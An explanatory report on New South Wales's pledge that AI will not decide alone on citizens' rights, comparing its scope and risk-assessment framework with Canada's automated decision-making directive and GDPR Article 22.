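# Government AI ethics principles and the rule that AI should not decide alone on citizens' rights

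## The New South Wales principles and the rule on unilateral decisions

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort applications, to flag people who may need help or closer scrutiny, and sometimes to decide whether a person receives a benefit or pays a penalty. Many governments have written ethics principles for their staff that set conditions on how agencies build, buy and run these systems. The principles commonly include a rule that AI should not decide alone on matters affecting people's rights. In its *AI Strategy*, the government of New South Wales (NSW), Australia's most populous state, promised not to use AI "to make unilateral decisions that impact our citizens or their human rights" (NSW Government, 2020). Five ethics principles, mandatory for state agencies, accompanied the promise.

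The government was concerned about the biases that AI can perpetuate when agencies use datasets without examining them closely, the legal complications of letting AI assist with decisions, and the ability of some systems to keep learning by themselves. It also warned that agencies would often need extra safeguards to make sure a system used the correct interpretation of the law. Victor Dominello, then the minister for digital government, wrote in his foreword to the NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence assurance framework* that AI, left unchecked, could magnify everyday biases and "cause unintended harm at scale". For example, a mistake about an eligibility rule in a system's code affects every file until somebody notices, rather than only the files one official handles.

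The government was also concerned about public trust. The strategy is mostly about how to use more AI in government, and the government thought it could not do that without public confidence. It asked more than a thousand members of the public, along with community groups and non-government organisations, what they thought of AI. People wanted better services, but many did not know what AI would mean for them or what would happen to their data. One message the government recorded from the consultation was that "No person will ever lose a right, privilege or entitlement without right of appeal".

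The NSW Government's *Strategy Overview* describes an online survey in which 65% of respondents agreed that a state AI strategy could provide for safe, ethical and effective use, though the site had gathered only 270 survey responses by October 2021. Even so, Digital Watch reported in *NSW privacy survey highlights concern over AI and data breaches* that 70% of respondents to a 2026 survey by the state's privacy regulator were worried about government use of AI and automated decisions.

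### Some legal terms

An administrative decision is a decision that a public body makes under a legal power, such as refusing a tenant's application for a rent subsidy, granting a pension, or taking money from a bank account to recover an unpaid fine. Parliament usually gives such a power to a named office-holder, for instance the head of a department. Since that person cannot read every application, they formally authorise other officials, called delegates, to use the power.

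Some rules leave the delegate no choice. If the law sets an income limit and the tenant earns more, the delegate has to refuse. Other rules give the delegate discretion, a legal power to choose between outcomes. For example, the law may permit a subsidy for a tenant who earns more than the limit but is in hardship. A computer can easily compare an income with a limit. Deciding whether this tenant's circumstances amount to hardship takes judgement about one person's life, and two sensible officials might disagree.

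A tenant who thinks the refusal is wrong may be able to seek merits review, in which another body, often a tribunal, reconsiders the case and can replace the decision. Judicial review is narrower. A court checks whether the agency acted lawfully, and if it finds a legal error, it normally sends the matter back for the agency to decide again, without ruling on whether the tenant should get the money. The tenant can also complain to an ombudsman, an independent official who investigates public bodies. An ombudsman can criticise an agency for unreasonable or unjust conduct even if it was lawful, but generally recommends a remedy rather than imposing one.

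Automated decision-making (ADM) here means using a computer system to do all or part of the work of reaching an administrative decision, whether or not the system counts as AI. The NSW Government calls a decision "AI-informed" when a person or agency relied on the output of an AI system in making it.

### The five principles

The five principles were community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, transparency, and accountability. The NSW Ombudsman's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) reprints them in full, with the evidence projects had to provide for each one. The Ombudsman is independent of the state government and did not have to follow the government's AI policy, but chose to adopt the principles.

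The community benefit principle required AI to be the most appropriate solution to the problem. A project team had to show that the project would clearly benefit the community or the government, that the team had considered other solutions and ruled them out, and that the project was connected to government priorities or the agency's own plans. For example, an agency that wanted to use AI to assess rent subsidies would have had to explain why an online form with a built-in calculator would not be enough.

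The fairness principle was mainly about data. Teams had to use a dataset that represented the problem, design the data model with diversity and inclusion in mind, and monitor both the model and its outputs regularly. The stated reason was that an algorithm with systematic, repeatable errors may produce prejudiced decisions. The privacy and security principle required teams to build in privacy protection from the start and to deal with cyber security and re-identification, the risk that somebody works out who a person is from data without names. People also had to receive enough information to give informed consent to the use of their data. This principle also required projects to complete an assurance process against all five principles.

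The rule on unilateral decisions rests mostly on the remaining two principles. Transparency was partly a duty to publish. Agencies had to make a project's objective and planned outcomes public, give the community some insight into the data and method, and announce changes, including the reuse of an existing system for a new purpose. They could withhold the method where an overriding public interest required it. But the headline of the principle was about appeals: "Review mechanisms will ensure citizens can question and challenge AI-based outcomes". Each team had to show how the public could do so. Publication supports appeals, since a tenant who does not know that a system assessed their application has little idea what to challenge.

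The accountability principle was the most strongly worded in the set: "AI-based functions and decisions must always be subject to human review and intervention". Teams had to show that the agency remained responsible for all AI-informed decisions and would monitor them, that human intervention was a key factor in decision-making, and that people with relevant expertise oversaw the project. They also needed a process for reviewing the system's development and outcomes.

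The words "subject to" weaken "always", because lawyers ordinarily call a decision subject to review when somebody could review it, whether or not anybody does. "Review" could mean an official reading the file before the refusal letter goes out, or a tribunal hearing months afterwards. In the sentence just before, the same principle describes AI as a powerful tool for "undertaking high-volume routine process work", which is hard to square with a person considering each case. An agency could therefore have complied in good faith with very different amounts of human involvement.

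### What "unilateral" could mean

The strategy does not define "unilateral". The word ordinarily describes an act that a party takes alone, and a government can stop AI from acting alone in at least three ways. It can have a person make every decision, let the system decide provided that a person can review and change the result, or hold the agency responsible for whatever the system does. The government's wording gives some support to each approach.

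Most people would probably take the promise to mean that a person makes every decision. In the same paragraph, the NSW Government described AI as "a tool to assist in decision-making", which implies that AI does not make the decision itself. IPC NSW, the state's Information and Privacy Commission, restated the accountability principle for its own employees in similar terms, saying that decision-making "remains the responsibility of staff". Service NSW, which handles many of the public's everyday dealings with the state, gives the clearest version. Its *How we define AI*, published on 2 July 2026, states that the agency does not use AI-based ADM for any formal administrative decision that affects a person's rights or access to government services. Where AI summarises or checks an application, staff must verify the information before they decide. This rule is usable because an auditor could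 test it by asking who decided a given case and when. But it applies only to Service NSW's own work, and only to ADM that uses AI.

The case for the second meaning, that a person must be able to review and change the result, is at least as strong. In the same paragraph as the promise, the government committed to making no AI-informed decision unless the people affected could get "a quick and efficient review". The NSW Government's *Building public trust* tells agencies to plan for review from the start of a project and to be able to explain any decision that AI informed. In the assurance framework, the government's example of irreversible harm is an AI system that wrongly denies somebody a pension "without an option to have that overturned". By this test, the harm would be reversible if an official could later grant the pension, even if the system had refused it with no human involved.

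Responsibility is the weakest of the three. The government wrote that any AI-informed decision "remains the responsibility of the agency using the technology", so an agency cannot blame the software or the company that sold it. The assurance framework required each project to have separate officers responsible for the use of the AI's insights or decisions, the project's outcomes, the system's technical performance and its data. No one person could hold all four roles. This helps prevent officers from blaming one another, but they are responsible for a system, and none of them has to look at any particular person's file.

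The rent subsidy example shows how much these meanings differ. Suppose the agency's system reads the tenant's payslips, calculates that the income is $40 a week over the limit, and sends a refusal letter without any official looking at the application. A senior officer is responsible for the system, a team checks its error rate every month, and the agency accepts the refusal as its own. The agency has kept the promise on the responsibility reading, but has broken it if the promise means that a person makes every decision.

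The agency passes the test of review if the letter explains how to ask for one and an official can reopen the file, see that a one-off overtime payment pushed the income up, and grant the subsidy. It fails if the official can only confirm that the system ran as intended. Even when the review succeeds, the tenant goes without the money in the meantime, and has to notice the mistake, know that a review exists and find the time to ask for one. An official who read the payslips before the letter went out might have spared the tenant this.

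The government's practice does not point clearly to the strictest meaning. Its assurance framework repeated the unilateral-decision sentence as something that the state's AI Ethics Policy "confirms". But the framework also included a risk scale, whose top level, "very high risk", covered systems that, without human input, make and carry out decisions that can harm people's wellbeing. One of its examples was "autonomous benefits eligibility reviews". If the promise required a person to make every decision, such a system would be prohibited and there would be no reason to rate its risk. The framework restricted risky systems without banning them outright. If a system could still cause significant or irreversible harm after mitigation, the team had to stop unless it obtained clear legal advice that the project could go ahead.

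This evidence is inconclusive because the same scale includes self-driving cars and automatic doors, and the government may have meant it as a general illustration of risk rather than a list of what agencies may do. The case studies in the 2020 strategy are stronger evidence because they describe systems that agencies were running or piloting. In hospital emergency departments, a tool identified the waiting patients most at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and gave the list to clinicians, so a person clearly stayed in charge. Revenue NSW, which collects fines, used a model to predict which people with overdue fines were vulnerable. It applied the model to a database of more than 500,000 people and in one year steered about 15,000 of them away from garnishee orders, legal notices that take the debt straight from a bank account.

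The NSW Government presented the Revenue NSW model as a success, and for those 15,000 people it probably was. But its account mentions no official who reviewed each prediction. A vulnerable person whom the model missed could still lose money from a bank account, which is surely an impact on a citizen. The government reported accuracy of over 97%, but an error rate of 3% across 500,000 people would still mean 15,000 mistakes. Whether this counts as AI deciding "unilaterally" depends on what the word means, and nothing in the strategy indicates which meaning is intended.

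### The change of policy in 2026

The promise and the principles were introduced together. The 2020 strategy set the direction, while a separate AI Ethics Policy bound public servants to the principles. A committee of outside and government experts, now the AI Review Committee, first met in April 2021 to advise on projects. The assurance framework followed, and its use became mandatory in March 2022, according to NSW Health's *National and state requirements*. Agencies now rate the risk of an AI use with its successor, the AI Assessment Framework (AIAF). Jihad Dib, the minister who introduced the AIAF, said in the NSW Government's *New AI framework upholds safe use of transformative technology* that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) was creating additional risks and that the safeguards had to keep pace. A 2024 circular made the Ethics Policy and the AIAF mandatory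 for all state agencies.

In September 2025 the government was setting up an Office for AI, whose tasks included establishing an operational policy (Cyber Daily, *New NSW government Office for AI will oversee public sector AI rollouts*, 2025). Digital NSW, the state's digital government body, announced a new version of the AIAF on 13 February 2026. On 6 August 2026, Gliddon (2026) reported in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* that the operational policy had replaced the Ethics Policy. The operational policy adopted the eight principles that the Australian Government had published in 2019 in place of the state's own five.

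The new duties Gliddon describes are mostly administrative. Each agency must appoint an accountable official, register all its AI uses, apply the AIAF where registration shows the need, and refer high-risk and critical-risk uses to the AI Review Committee for advice. The policy does not cover simple automation that follows fixed logic. Neither Gliddon's account nor the one-sentence description in Digital NSW's *NSW AI Operational Policy* mentions a ban on unilateral decisions. Omission from a news report and a one-line summary is only weak evidence that the policy itself lacks the sentence. However, the Ethics Policy, which "confirmed" the promise for agencies, no longer applies.

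Four of the eight national principles largely match the state's own: fairness, accountability, privacy and security, and transparency, which the national version pairs with explainability. A fifth, on the wellbeing of people, society and the environment, is a broader version of the state's community benefit principle. The other three are reliability and safety, human-centred values, and contestability, which is the chance to challenge an AI system or its results. The state had already encountered the national principles in the Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), a joint publication with the states and territories that follows the same eight headings, although NSW Health describes that framework as advisory. The principles are now compulsory for NSW agencies, but they began as voluntary standards that companies such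 as Microsoft and Telstra had agreed to test, as Digital Watch noted in *Australia releases AI ethics principles*.

The new wording on human oversight is weaker. Under the old state accountability principle, AI-based decisions "must always" be subject to human review and intervention. Under the Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles*, the people responsible for each phase of an AI system's life should be identifiable and accountable, and "human oversight of AI systems should be enabled". The change from reviewing decisions to overseeing systems may matter more than the change from "must always" to "should". A manager who watches error rates and can switch the software off is overseeing a system, but may have no way to reopen a decision to refuse one tenant.

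The two sets of principles are more evenly matched on contestability. The national principles give it a separate heading, whereas the state had included it under transparency, and they call for "a timely process" through which people can challenge an AI system's use as well as its outcomes. So the tenant could object to the agency's using the system at all, and so could a community or group. The state's wording was mostly about questioning data use and results. But the national principle applies only when a system "significantly impacts" a person, a group or the environment, a threshold the state's principle did not have. Somebody has to judge what is significant. Losing a rent subsidy would surely qualify, but the agency might decide that a two-week delay in paying it does not.

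Together, the national principles on accountability and contestability support a right to challenge a decision and a duty on identifiable people to answer for the system. Neither requires a person to make the decision. Agencies can still commit to more, as Service NSW does in its July statement. The NSW Ombudsman also adopted the five older principles as its policy in January 2026, including the word "always". That policy is not due for review until January 2027.

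## Which systems and decisions the rule covers

The New South Wales promise applies only if a system counts as AI, the system makes the decision by itself, and the decision affects citizens or their human rights. Comparable rules in Canada and the European Union (EU) do not require the system to be AI. They also differ from the New South Wales promise on what counts as a decision and whom it has to affect.

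### What agencies use

The NSW Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024) gives the fullest picture of the automated decision-making (ADM) systems that the state's agencies use. As far as the Ombudsman knew, it was the first attempt in Australia to list a government's ADM systems comprehensively. Weatherall, Henman and colleagues (2024) describe the research behind it in *Automated Decision-Making in NSW*. They surveyed 206 state departments and agencies and all 128 local councils, and searched websites, annual reports and procurement records. They included systems that only gathered facts or made a recommendation, but left out clinical decisions and purely internal processes.

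Seventy-seven state bodies and 35 councils answered the survey, reporting 213 systems. The Ombudsman then wrote to every department, including those that had ignored the survey, and the list grew to 275 systems, 198 in state bodies and 77 in councils. iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector* put participation at a quarter of 439 public bodies. The researchers' own figures give 112 of 334, or about a third. Since 112 is also about a quarter of 439, the two accounts probably differ only in how many bodies they counted.

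The list is almost certainly too short. The search of public documents found 150 possible systems at 67 councils alone, although some may never have gone into use. Taking part was voluntary, and a few officials told the Ombudsman's office informally that they feared unwanted scrutiny. Others did not accept that their systems were ADM and preferred to call them "workflow systems" or "digital systems".

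Much of the technology that agencies did report was not very advanced. At state level, the most common type was structured decision-making, which guides an official through a decision. It featured in 45 of the 99 state systems that the researchers could classify by technology.

### Is the system AI?

The state's AI Operational Policy of 2026 does not apply to standard automation and analytics that follow predefined logic, if they "do not generate predictions or recommendations used to inform or automate decisions". According to Gliddon, the policy therefore excludes macros and scripts (short programs for routine steps), descriptive analytics, and deterministic rules-based processes. A deterministic process always gives the same output for the same input, like a program that refuses every rent subsidy application above the income limit. Descriptive analytics summarises past events, for instance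 in a chart of last month's refusals.

The exclusion has two conditions, which can support different conclusions. Suppose a fixed rule produces a note advising an official to refuse the tenant. The rule is a deterministic process, which suggests that the policy does not apply, but the note is a recommendation, which suggests that it does. If the agency then lets the same rule send the refusal directly, without an official, the case for exclusion is stronger because it is harder to say that the system recommends anything. On this reading, an agency could avoid the policy by removing the official. The government presumably did not intend that, and could prevent it by treating an automatic refusal as a recommendation that the system carries out itself.

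Systems that only apply fixed rules have caused some of the best-known harm from automation. *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems* (Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues, 2025) gives these examples of simple automation: the federal Robodebt scheme, the garnishee orders at Revenue NSW, and Horizon, the software at the centre of the UK Post Office scandal, in which innocent people went to jail. Such systems also fail in smaller ways. The NSW registry of births automatically registers a baby if the parents' information matches hospital data and passes the registry's rules. The law prohibits obscene or offensive names, but the designers had not planned for parents who chose one, and a journalist managed to register the name "Methamphetamine Rules".

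Bello y Villarino and colleagues also tried to measure how much a framework limited to AI would miss. They assessed whether each of 163 state systems from the Ombudsman's data posed "potential elevated risk" under the 2024 version of the AI Assessment Framework (AIAF), and whether it was AI. The NSW Government defined AI very loosely, as a computer's ability to do tasks that normally need human intelligence, and the researchers found this definition impossible to apply from outside an agency. They instead used the definition in the EU's AI Act, which requires a system to infer how to produce its output. The European Commission's guidance excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

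The researchers could answer both questions for 113 systems. Of the 49 that potentially posed elevated risk, 29 were not AI. AI was slightly less common among these 49 systems (41%) than among the others (47%), so in this sample, whether a system used AI was a poor indicator of its risk. The 29 non-AI systems included a decision tree that Corrective Services NSW uses to help classify prison inmates and a system that processes food licences in bulk.

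These numbers are rough. One researcher rated the systems from short descriptions, and a second, who checked 34 of them, agreed on only 18, although in most of the other cases one of the two could not tell. The test for risk was also easy to meet, since one warning sign was enough. The government told officials to apply the AIAF when in doubt, so they might have treated some of the 29 as AI. But even if they had included ten, 19 systems with potential elevated risk would still have been outside the AIAF.

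The original framework also excluded systems already running when it began in March 2022, and the NSW Ombudsman found that some systems had been in use for more than a decade. iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk* quotes the auditor as accepting that Revenue NSW was not required to reassess its existing tools.

There are still decent arguments for a narrow scope. Each system the AIAF covers means more forms, more records and perhaps a referral to the AI Review Committee. An agency that had to do this for every online calculator would have less time for the systems that need it. AI also has its own problems, because some models change as they learn and even their developers may struggle to explain a result, whereas an auditor can read a fixed rule. Limiting the scope to AI is also supposed to make it clear to officials when they have a duty.

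In practice, it may be unclear which systems the rule covers. Weatherall and colleagues describe agencies receiving AI features in routine updates to software they already owned, sometimes switched on by default, and it's hard to say when such an update should trigger a new assessment. Officials also have a reason to decide that a borderline system is not AI, because that saves them work. Bello y Villarino and colleagues add that an agency might keep an outdated rules-based system to avoid the extra scrutiny.

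The case for a narrow scope is strongest for technical checks designed around machine learning, and much weaker for a promise that AI will not decide alone, where the concern is that nobody looked at the person's case. A tenant refused because a one-off overtime payment pushed them over the income limit is no better off if the software was simple.

Canada's federal government instead defines coverage by the system's role in the decision. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covered "any system, tool, or statistical model" that a department used to decide a client's case or to carry out a related assessment. The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, and the text now refers to "any automated decision system" used for the same purpose.

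Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is in scope if it replaces or assists human judgement, whether it uses machine learning or fixed rules. It is out of scope if it only does calculations, applies straightforward criteria from a law or regulation, such as a minimum age of 18, or performs clerical tasks, such as checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field. So the directive would cover a program that assesses hardship using a checklist written by the agency, but not one that compares the tenant's income with a limit in the regulations.

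The directive does not cover calculators, which removes most of the worry about workload. But some questions that look like arithmetic to a programmer, such as whether a one-off overtime payment counts as income, are questions of legal interpretation, and an agency that misses the difference will wrongly conclude that the directive does not apply. The directive also has large gaps unrelated to technology. It does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, or the armed forces, and it does not cover national security systems. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt unless the department significantly modifies them.

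### Does the system decide?

When an AI tool only recommends and an official decides, the official has, at least formally, made the decision. The tool therefore seems to fall outside the ban on unilateral decisions. Whether the ban should cover it depends on how much the official adds to the recommendation.

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article does not mention AI. The most important exception for governments is that a law can authorise automated decisions if it also protects the people affected.

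An agency could try to get around the word "solely" by having an official click "approve" on each result, and regulators have tried to prevent this. The UK kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and under the UK rules a decision is solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement (the law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*). In July 2025 the Dutch regulator issued guidance under which the person checking a result has to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use (Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*). A system need not use AI to be covered by the UK rules, as the ICO's *What is ADM*, guidance from the country's data protection regulator, makes clear.

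The EU Court of Justice went further in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that assesses people's creditworthiness for businesses. Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) describes SCHUFA's scoring system, which predicted how a person would probably behave in future. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. The company gave her only general information and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

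The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in the law. The bank could say its staff had made the decision, and SCHUFA could say it had only supplied a number. The applicant would then have no one to ask for a proper explanation, since the bank did not know how the score worked.

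The ruling doesn't specify how strong "strongly" has to be. It also concerned two separate companies, whereas a government agency often produces the score and makes the decision itself. But the reasoning applies fairly well to agencies too. Suppose a model marks the tenant's application as "likely ineligible", and officials agree with such marks in 98 cases out of 100. That percentage alone doesn't show whether the model is very good or nobody is really checking. If officials are simply following the mark, a European court could well treat the mark as the decision.

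New South Wales has no equivalent test. The NSW Government ruled out only unilateral decisions, so the ban does not cover a tool that only makes recommendations, at least on the ordinary meaning of the words. The promise of a quick review still applies to such a tool, and the Operational Policy covers AI recommendations that inform decisions.

According to *When Is a Decision Automated*, governments often defend a tool by arguing that it does not make the final decision, as the UK did with an algorithm for visa applications. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a reason not to accept this argument as sufficient. The system that assessed risk did not make the final decision there either, but thousands of families went into debt after accusations against them, and the authorities took more than a thousand children into care. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

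Canada's directive covers partial automation. It applies even if an officer makes the final decision, and the Government of Canada includes systems that give the officer a score, a summary or a recommendation. The NSW Ombudsman also counted such systems as automated decision-making, and warned that agencies sometimes wrongly assume a system doesn't qualify if a person is involved somewhere in the process.

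Some cases are difficult however the rule is worded. One system in the Ombudsman's data handles wills online and decides, based on risk, which documents a senior employee must examine. The two researchers who rated it under the AIAF disagreed. One thought it influenced an administrative decision, while the other doubted this because the senior employee still made the decision. But that employee may never see a will that the system passed as low risk.

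### Does the decision affect people's rights?

The promise covers decisions that "impact our citizens or their human rights". Taken literally, this leaves out a permanent resident who applies for the rent subsidy and an overseas student who receives a fine. The mention of human rights does not cover them either, because "their" refers to citizens. The government probably meant the public in general, since the same page of the strategy also mentions "customers", and it would be strange to promise a human decision to an Australian citizen but not to a non-citizen with the same application. A rule about rights should state this explicitly rather than rely on a generous reading.

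The Canadian and European rules are clearer. Canada's directive protects clients regardless of nationality or location, and also covers businesses and federal employees. The GDPR protects individuals regardless of nationality, but not companies. Under both, coverage depends on how a decision affects someone. Canada's test is whether the decision could affect legal rights, privileges or interests.

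The New South Wales promise is the broadest of the three on small sums. "Impact" has no minimum, so a $20 late fee would qualify. The fee would also count under Article 22(1), because a legal duty to pay is a legal effect whatever the amount. Minor benefits are harder to classify. New South Wales refunds part of some motorists' road tolls through an automated system, and the researchers who rated it under the AIAF again disagreed. One thought the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect, partly because so many people use the scheme, but the other did not. A threshold based on the typical case will miss drivers for whom $20 may be a week's lunch money.

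Choosing whom to investigate is a harder case still, because the choice itself takes nothing away. Someone a model selects for a fraud check may lose nothing if the investigator finds no problem, or may spend weeks gathering documents while their payments stop. Canada counts launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision, and its directive covers both estimating the probability of fraud and using facial recognition to pick people for extra scrutiny. Under the GDPR, the selection would have to affect the person about as much as a legal decision would. A routine request for a payslip probably would not meet that standard, but suspending payments during the check probably would. In New South Wales, the word "impact" seems wide enough to cover both, provided the AI made the choice alone.

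### Four systems compared

The table applies these rules to four hypothetical systems. The fines engine uses fixed rules to add a penalty when somebody files a form late, and no official looks at the case. This penalty is administrative, and EU law has a separate directive for criminal matters. The fraud model, trained on past cases, scores each benefit claim, and an official then chooses which claims to investigate. The chatbot answers the public's questions about benefits and helps people fill in the application. The drafting assistant turns an official's notes into a letter after the official has decided.

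| System | New South Wales promise | Canada's directive | GDPR Article 22(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines rules engine | AI: probably not. Decides: yes. Affects people: yes. **Outside.** | AI: irrelevant. Decides: yes. Affects people: yes. **Inside, unless it only applies plain rules from legislation.** | AI: irrelevant. Decides: yes. Affects people: yes. **Inside, though a law may authorise it.** |
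| Fraud-risk score | AI: yes. Decides: no, if the official really chooses. Affects people: yes. **Probably outside.** | AI: irrelevant. Decides: no, but assists. Affects people: yes. **Inside.** | AI: irrelevant. Decides: yes, if officials draw strongly on the score. Affects people: depends on what the investigation involves. **Unclear.** |
| Benefits chatbot | AI: yes. Decides: no. Affects people: possibly, through bad advice. **Outside.** | AI: irrelevant. Decides: no. Affects people: possibly. **Outside if it only directs people to information; inside if it assesses them for an officer.** | AI: irrelevant. Decides: no, unless it turns people away. Affects people: possibly. **Usually outside.** |
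| Drafting assistant | AI: yes. Decides: no. Affects people: very little. **Outside.** | AI: irrelevant. Decides: no. Affects people: very little. **Outside.** |

The fines engine is the only one of the four that clearly decides without a person, and the New South Wales promise probably does not cover it. The government could fix this by extending the promise to all automated decision-making. It would then have to say whether it wants an official to look at every late fee, a question it has not had to answer while the promise is limited to AI.

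Systems that the rule does not cover are still regulated. The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives a public chatbot that helps people apply for services as an example of a high-risk system. The chatbot could collect sensitive information and influence the advice people receive, so the agency would have to complete privacy, security and legal checks and send the project to the AI Review Committee. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant not to bother applying for a subsidy, the tenant can miss out on it even though nobody has refused it.

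Whether the rule covers a drafting assistant depends on how officials use it. If an official pastes in a tenant's file and asks for a summary before deciding, Canada's directive applies, because the summary helps determine eligibility. The NSW Government's *AI Assurance Framework* (2022) exempted widely available commercial products that an agency used as intended and did not customise. An agency could therefore have bought an ordinary writing tool without any assessment, and its staff could later have begun relying on it to read evidence without installing anything new.

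## How risk assessment sets the level of human involvement

A rule that AI must not decide alone leaves open whether an official has to read every application, check a sample, or be available when somebody complains. Governments usually deal with this by rating each system's risk and attaching heavier duties to higher ratings. New South Wales uses its AI Assessment Framework (AIAF) for this. Canada uses a points score, which also determines whether a person has to make the final decision.

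### The AIAF step by step

An agency starts by registering its use of AI. Since August 2026 it has done this in the online AIAF Platform, and it goes on to an assessment only if registration shows that one is needed, as Gliddon reports. Before that, agencies had to complete an assessment in an Excel workbook for every use of AI.

The assessment begins with 16 questions. According to Digital NSW's *AI for public servants*, they cover topics such as how autonomously the system works, what data it uses, and what kind of decisions it makes or influences. The tool then calculates the risk rating from the answers, whereas under the original framework the team chose its own rating.

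CSIRO's *Building trust in government AI* explains how risk assessment sets the level of human involvement. The data science arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, helped the state with the redesign. The method separates intrinsic risk from design risk. Intrinsic risk would exist even if a person or ordinary software did the job, and depends on factors such as the purpose of the work, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether anyone could undo the harm. Design risk comes from choices the agency makes, such as letting the system act without approval or giving people no way to have a mistake corrected. Better design can reduce design risk but not intrinsic risk, because a decision about somebody's home is equally important however the system is designed.

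The tool then applies four layers of logic. It treats some uses as high risk by default, such as those involving health, safety or fundamental rights. It also looks for dangerous combinations, for example sensitive data with no means of redress. A safety-net layer is meant to catch serious risks that the other checks missed, and a scoring layer adds up points and compares the total with the earlier results. The extra layers are there because, with a simple total, a system that did very badly on one serious question and well on the others could look safe.

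Depending on the rating and the team's answers, the team may have to complete a privacy impact assessment, a human rights impact assessment or a cyber security review, according to Digital NSW's *NSW Artificial Intelligence Assessment Framework* (2024). Bias testing is another possible safeguard. A public chatbot like the one in the government's example of a high-risk system would have to meet accessibility requirements and go through privacy, security and legal checks. In 2022, the NSW Government gave a "public facing chatbot" as an example of midrange risk. The stricter rating seems right for a chatbot that advises people about their own applications, but hardly necessary for one that only gives opening hours.

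There is also a "deep dive", a longer set of questions that links risks to recommended controls and adds any new risks to a register. Digital NSW describes it as a tool for higher-risk uses, although the workbook lists it as optional but recommended. Someone must then record sign-off, and the agency must save the completed file, list high-risk and critical-risk uses in its own AI register, and refer those uses to the AI Review Committee. Projects with budgets above $5 million receive extra central oversight.

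The team must repeat the assessment whenever the system's features, datasets, purposes or decision contexts change. If a chatbot that helped tenants fill in a rent subsidy form began to tell them whether they qualified, the agency would need a new assessment even if the software was the same. When the assessment itself was redesigned, agencies did not have to reassess systems under the new version unless their scope, risk or features had changed greatly since the last evaluation, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*.

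### What the AI Review Committee can do

The Committee can advise an agency but cannot forbid a project. Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* describes the Committee's guidance as advisory, "with agencies retaining full decision-making authority and accountability". Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, chairs the Committee. Most of the other members are outside specialists in fields such as data science, privacy and cyber security, but the deputy secretary of Digital NSW and an assistant police commissioner are also members.

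The government has changed which projects reach the Committee. In 2022, agencies had to refer large projects and any others whose risk was still midrange or higher after mitigation. Australian Government Architecture, a federal catalogue of policies and standards, describes a later version that raised that risk threshold to high. The current tool rates risk before considering mitigation, so a team should not be able to avoid referral by promising safeguards.

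Advice can still have an effect. The Committee passed a dozen projects in its first year, and all of them needed changes, according to Brookes in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework*. Under the 2022 framework, an agency that rejected a recommendation had to document its reasons. A department head who had ignored written advice would find it awkward to explain that to an auditor after something went wrong, though this pressure works best on agencies that expect scrutiny.

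One of the first projects the Committee reviewed was Transport for NSW's automated enforcement of seatbelt laws. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports that no person sees most of the images, but at least three people review each potential offence before the driver receives a fine. The software can therefore clear a driver without human review, but it cannot penalise one. This is a sensible division of work, and it defines the human role much more specifically than a risk rating of "high" does.

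Digital NSW's descriptions of the AIAF do not mention a rating at which a person has to make the decision. A high rating brings more checks and a referral, and the lawyers, the Committee and the agency then judge what human role is appropriate. Human involvement also affects the rating itself. CSIRO lists "Autonomy & Human Override" among the design risks that an agency can reduce, so a system whose results need an official's approval may receive a lower rating than one that acts alone. Because a lower rating brings fewer other safeguards, it is fair only if the official really checks the results before approving them.

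### Canada's points system

In Canada, a risk score determines what a person has to do. Federal departments covered by the directive on automated decision-making must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. They complete it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the final results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in October 2025, explains the scoring.

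The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, which add up to the raw impact score. Questions about data account for up to 55 points and those about the system's impact for up to 52. The rest cover the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The mitigation questions are scored separately, up to 75 points, and cover measures such as consulting the people affected, checking data quality and keeping an audit trail. The department deducts 15% from the raw score only if the mitigation score is at least 60 points, or 80% of the maximum.

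The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four impact levels the system falls into. The table shows the directive's duties as they stood before the June 2025 amendments. Under the current instructions, the extent of human involvement and the type of peer review still depend on the level.

| Impact level | Score | Final decision | Peer review | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
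| I: little or none | 0–25% | System may decide alone | None | No special approval |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | System may decide alone | At least one expert | No special approval |
| III: high | 51–75% | A person must decide | At least one expert | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | A person must decide | At least two experts | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

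Suppose a department wants a model to assess which tenants are in enough hardship to receive a housing benefit. The team's answers score 28 points for data, 32 for impact, 10 for the project, 9 for the system, 9 for the algorithm and 4 for the decision. The total is 92 points, 54% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III. The mitigation answers score 59 of 75 points, just under 79%, so there is no deduction. The system therefore stays at Level III, and an official must make the final decision on every tenant.

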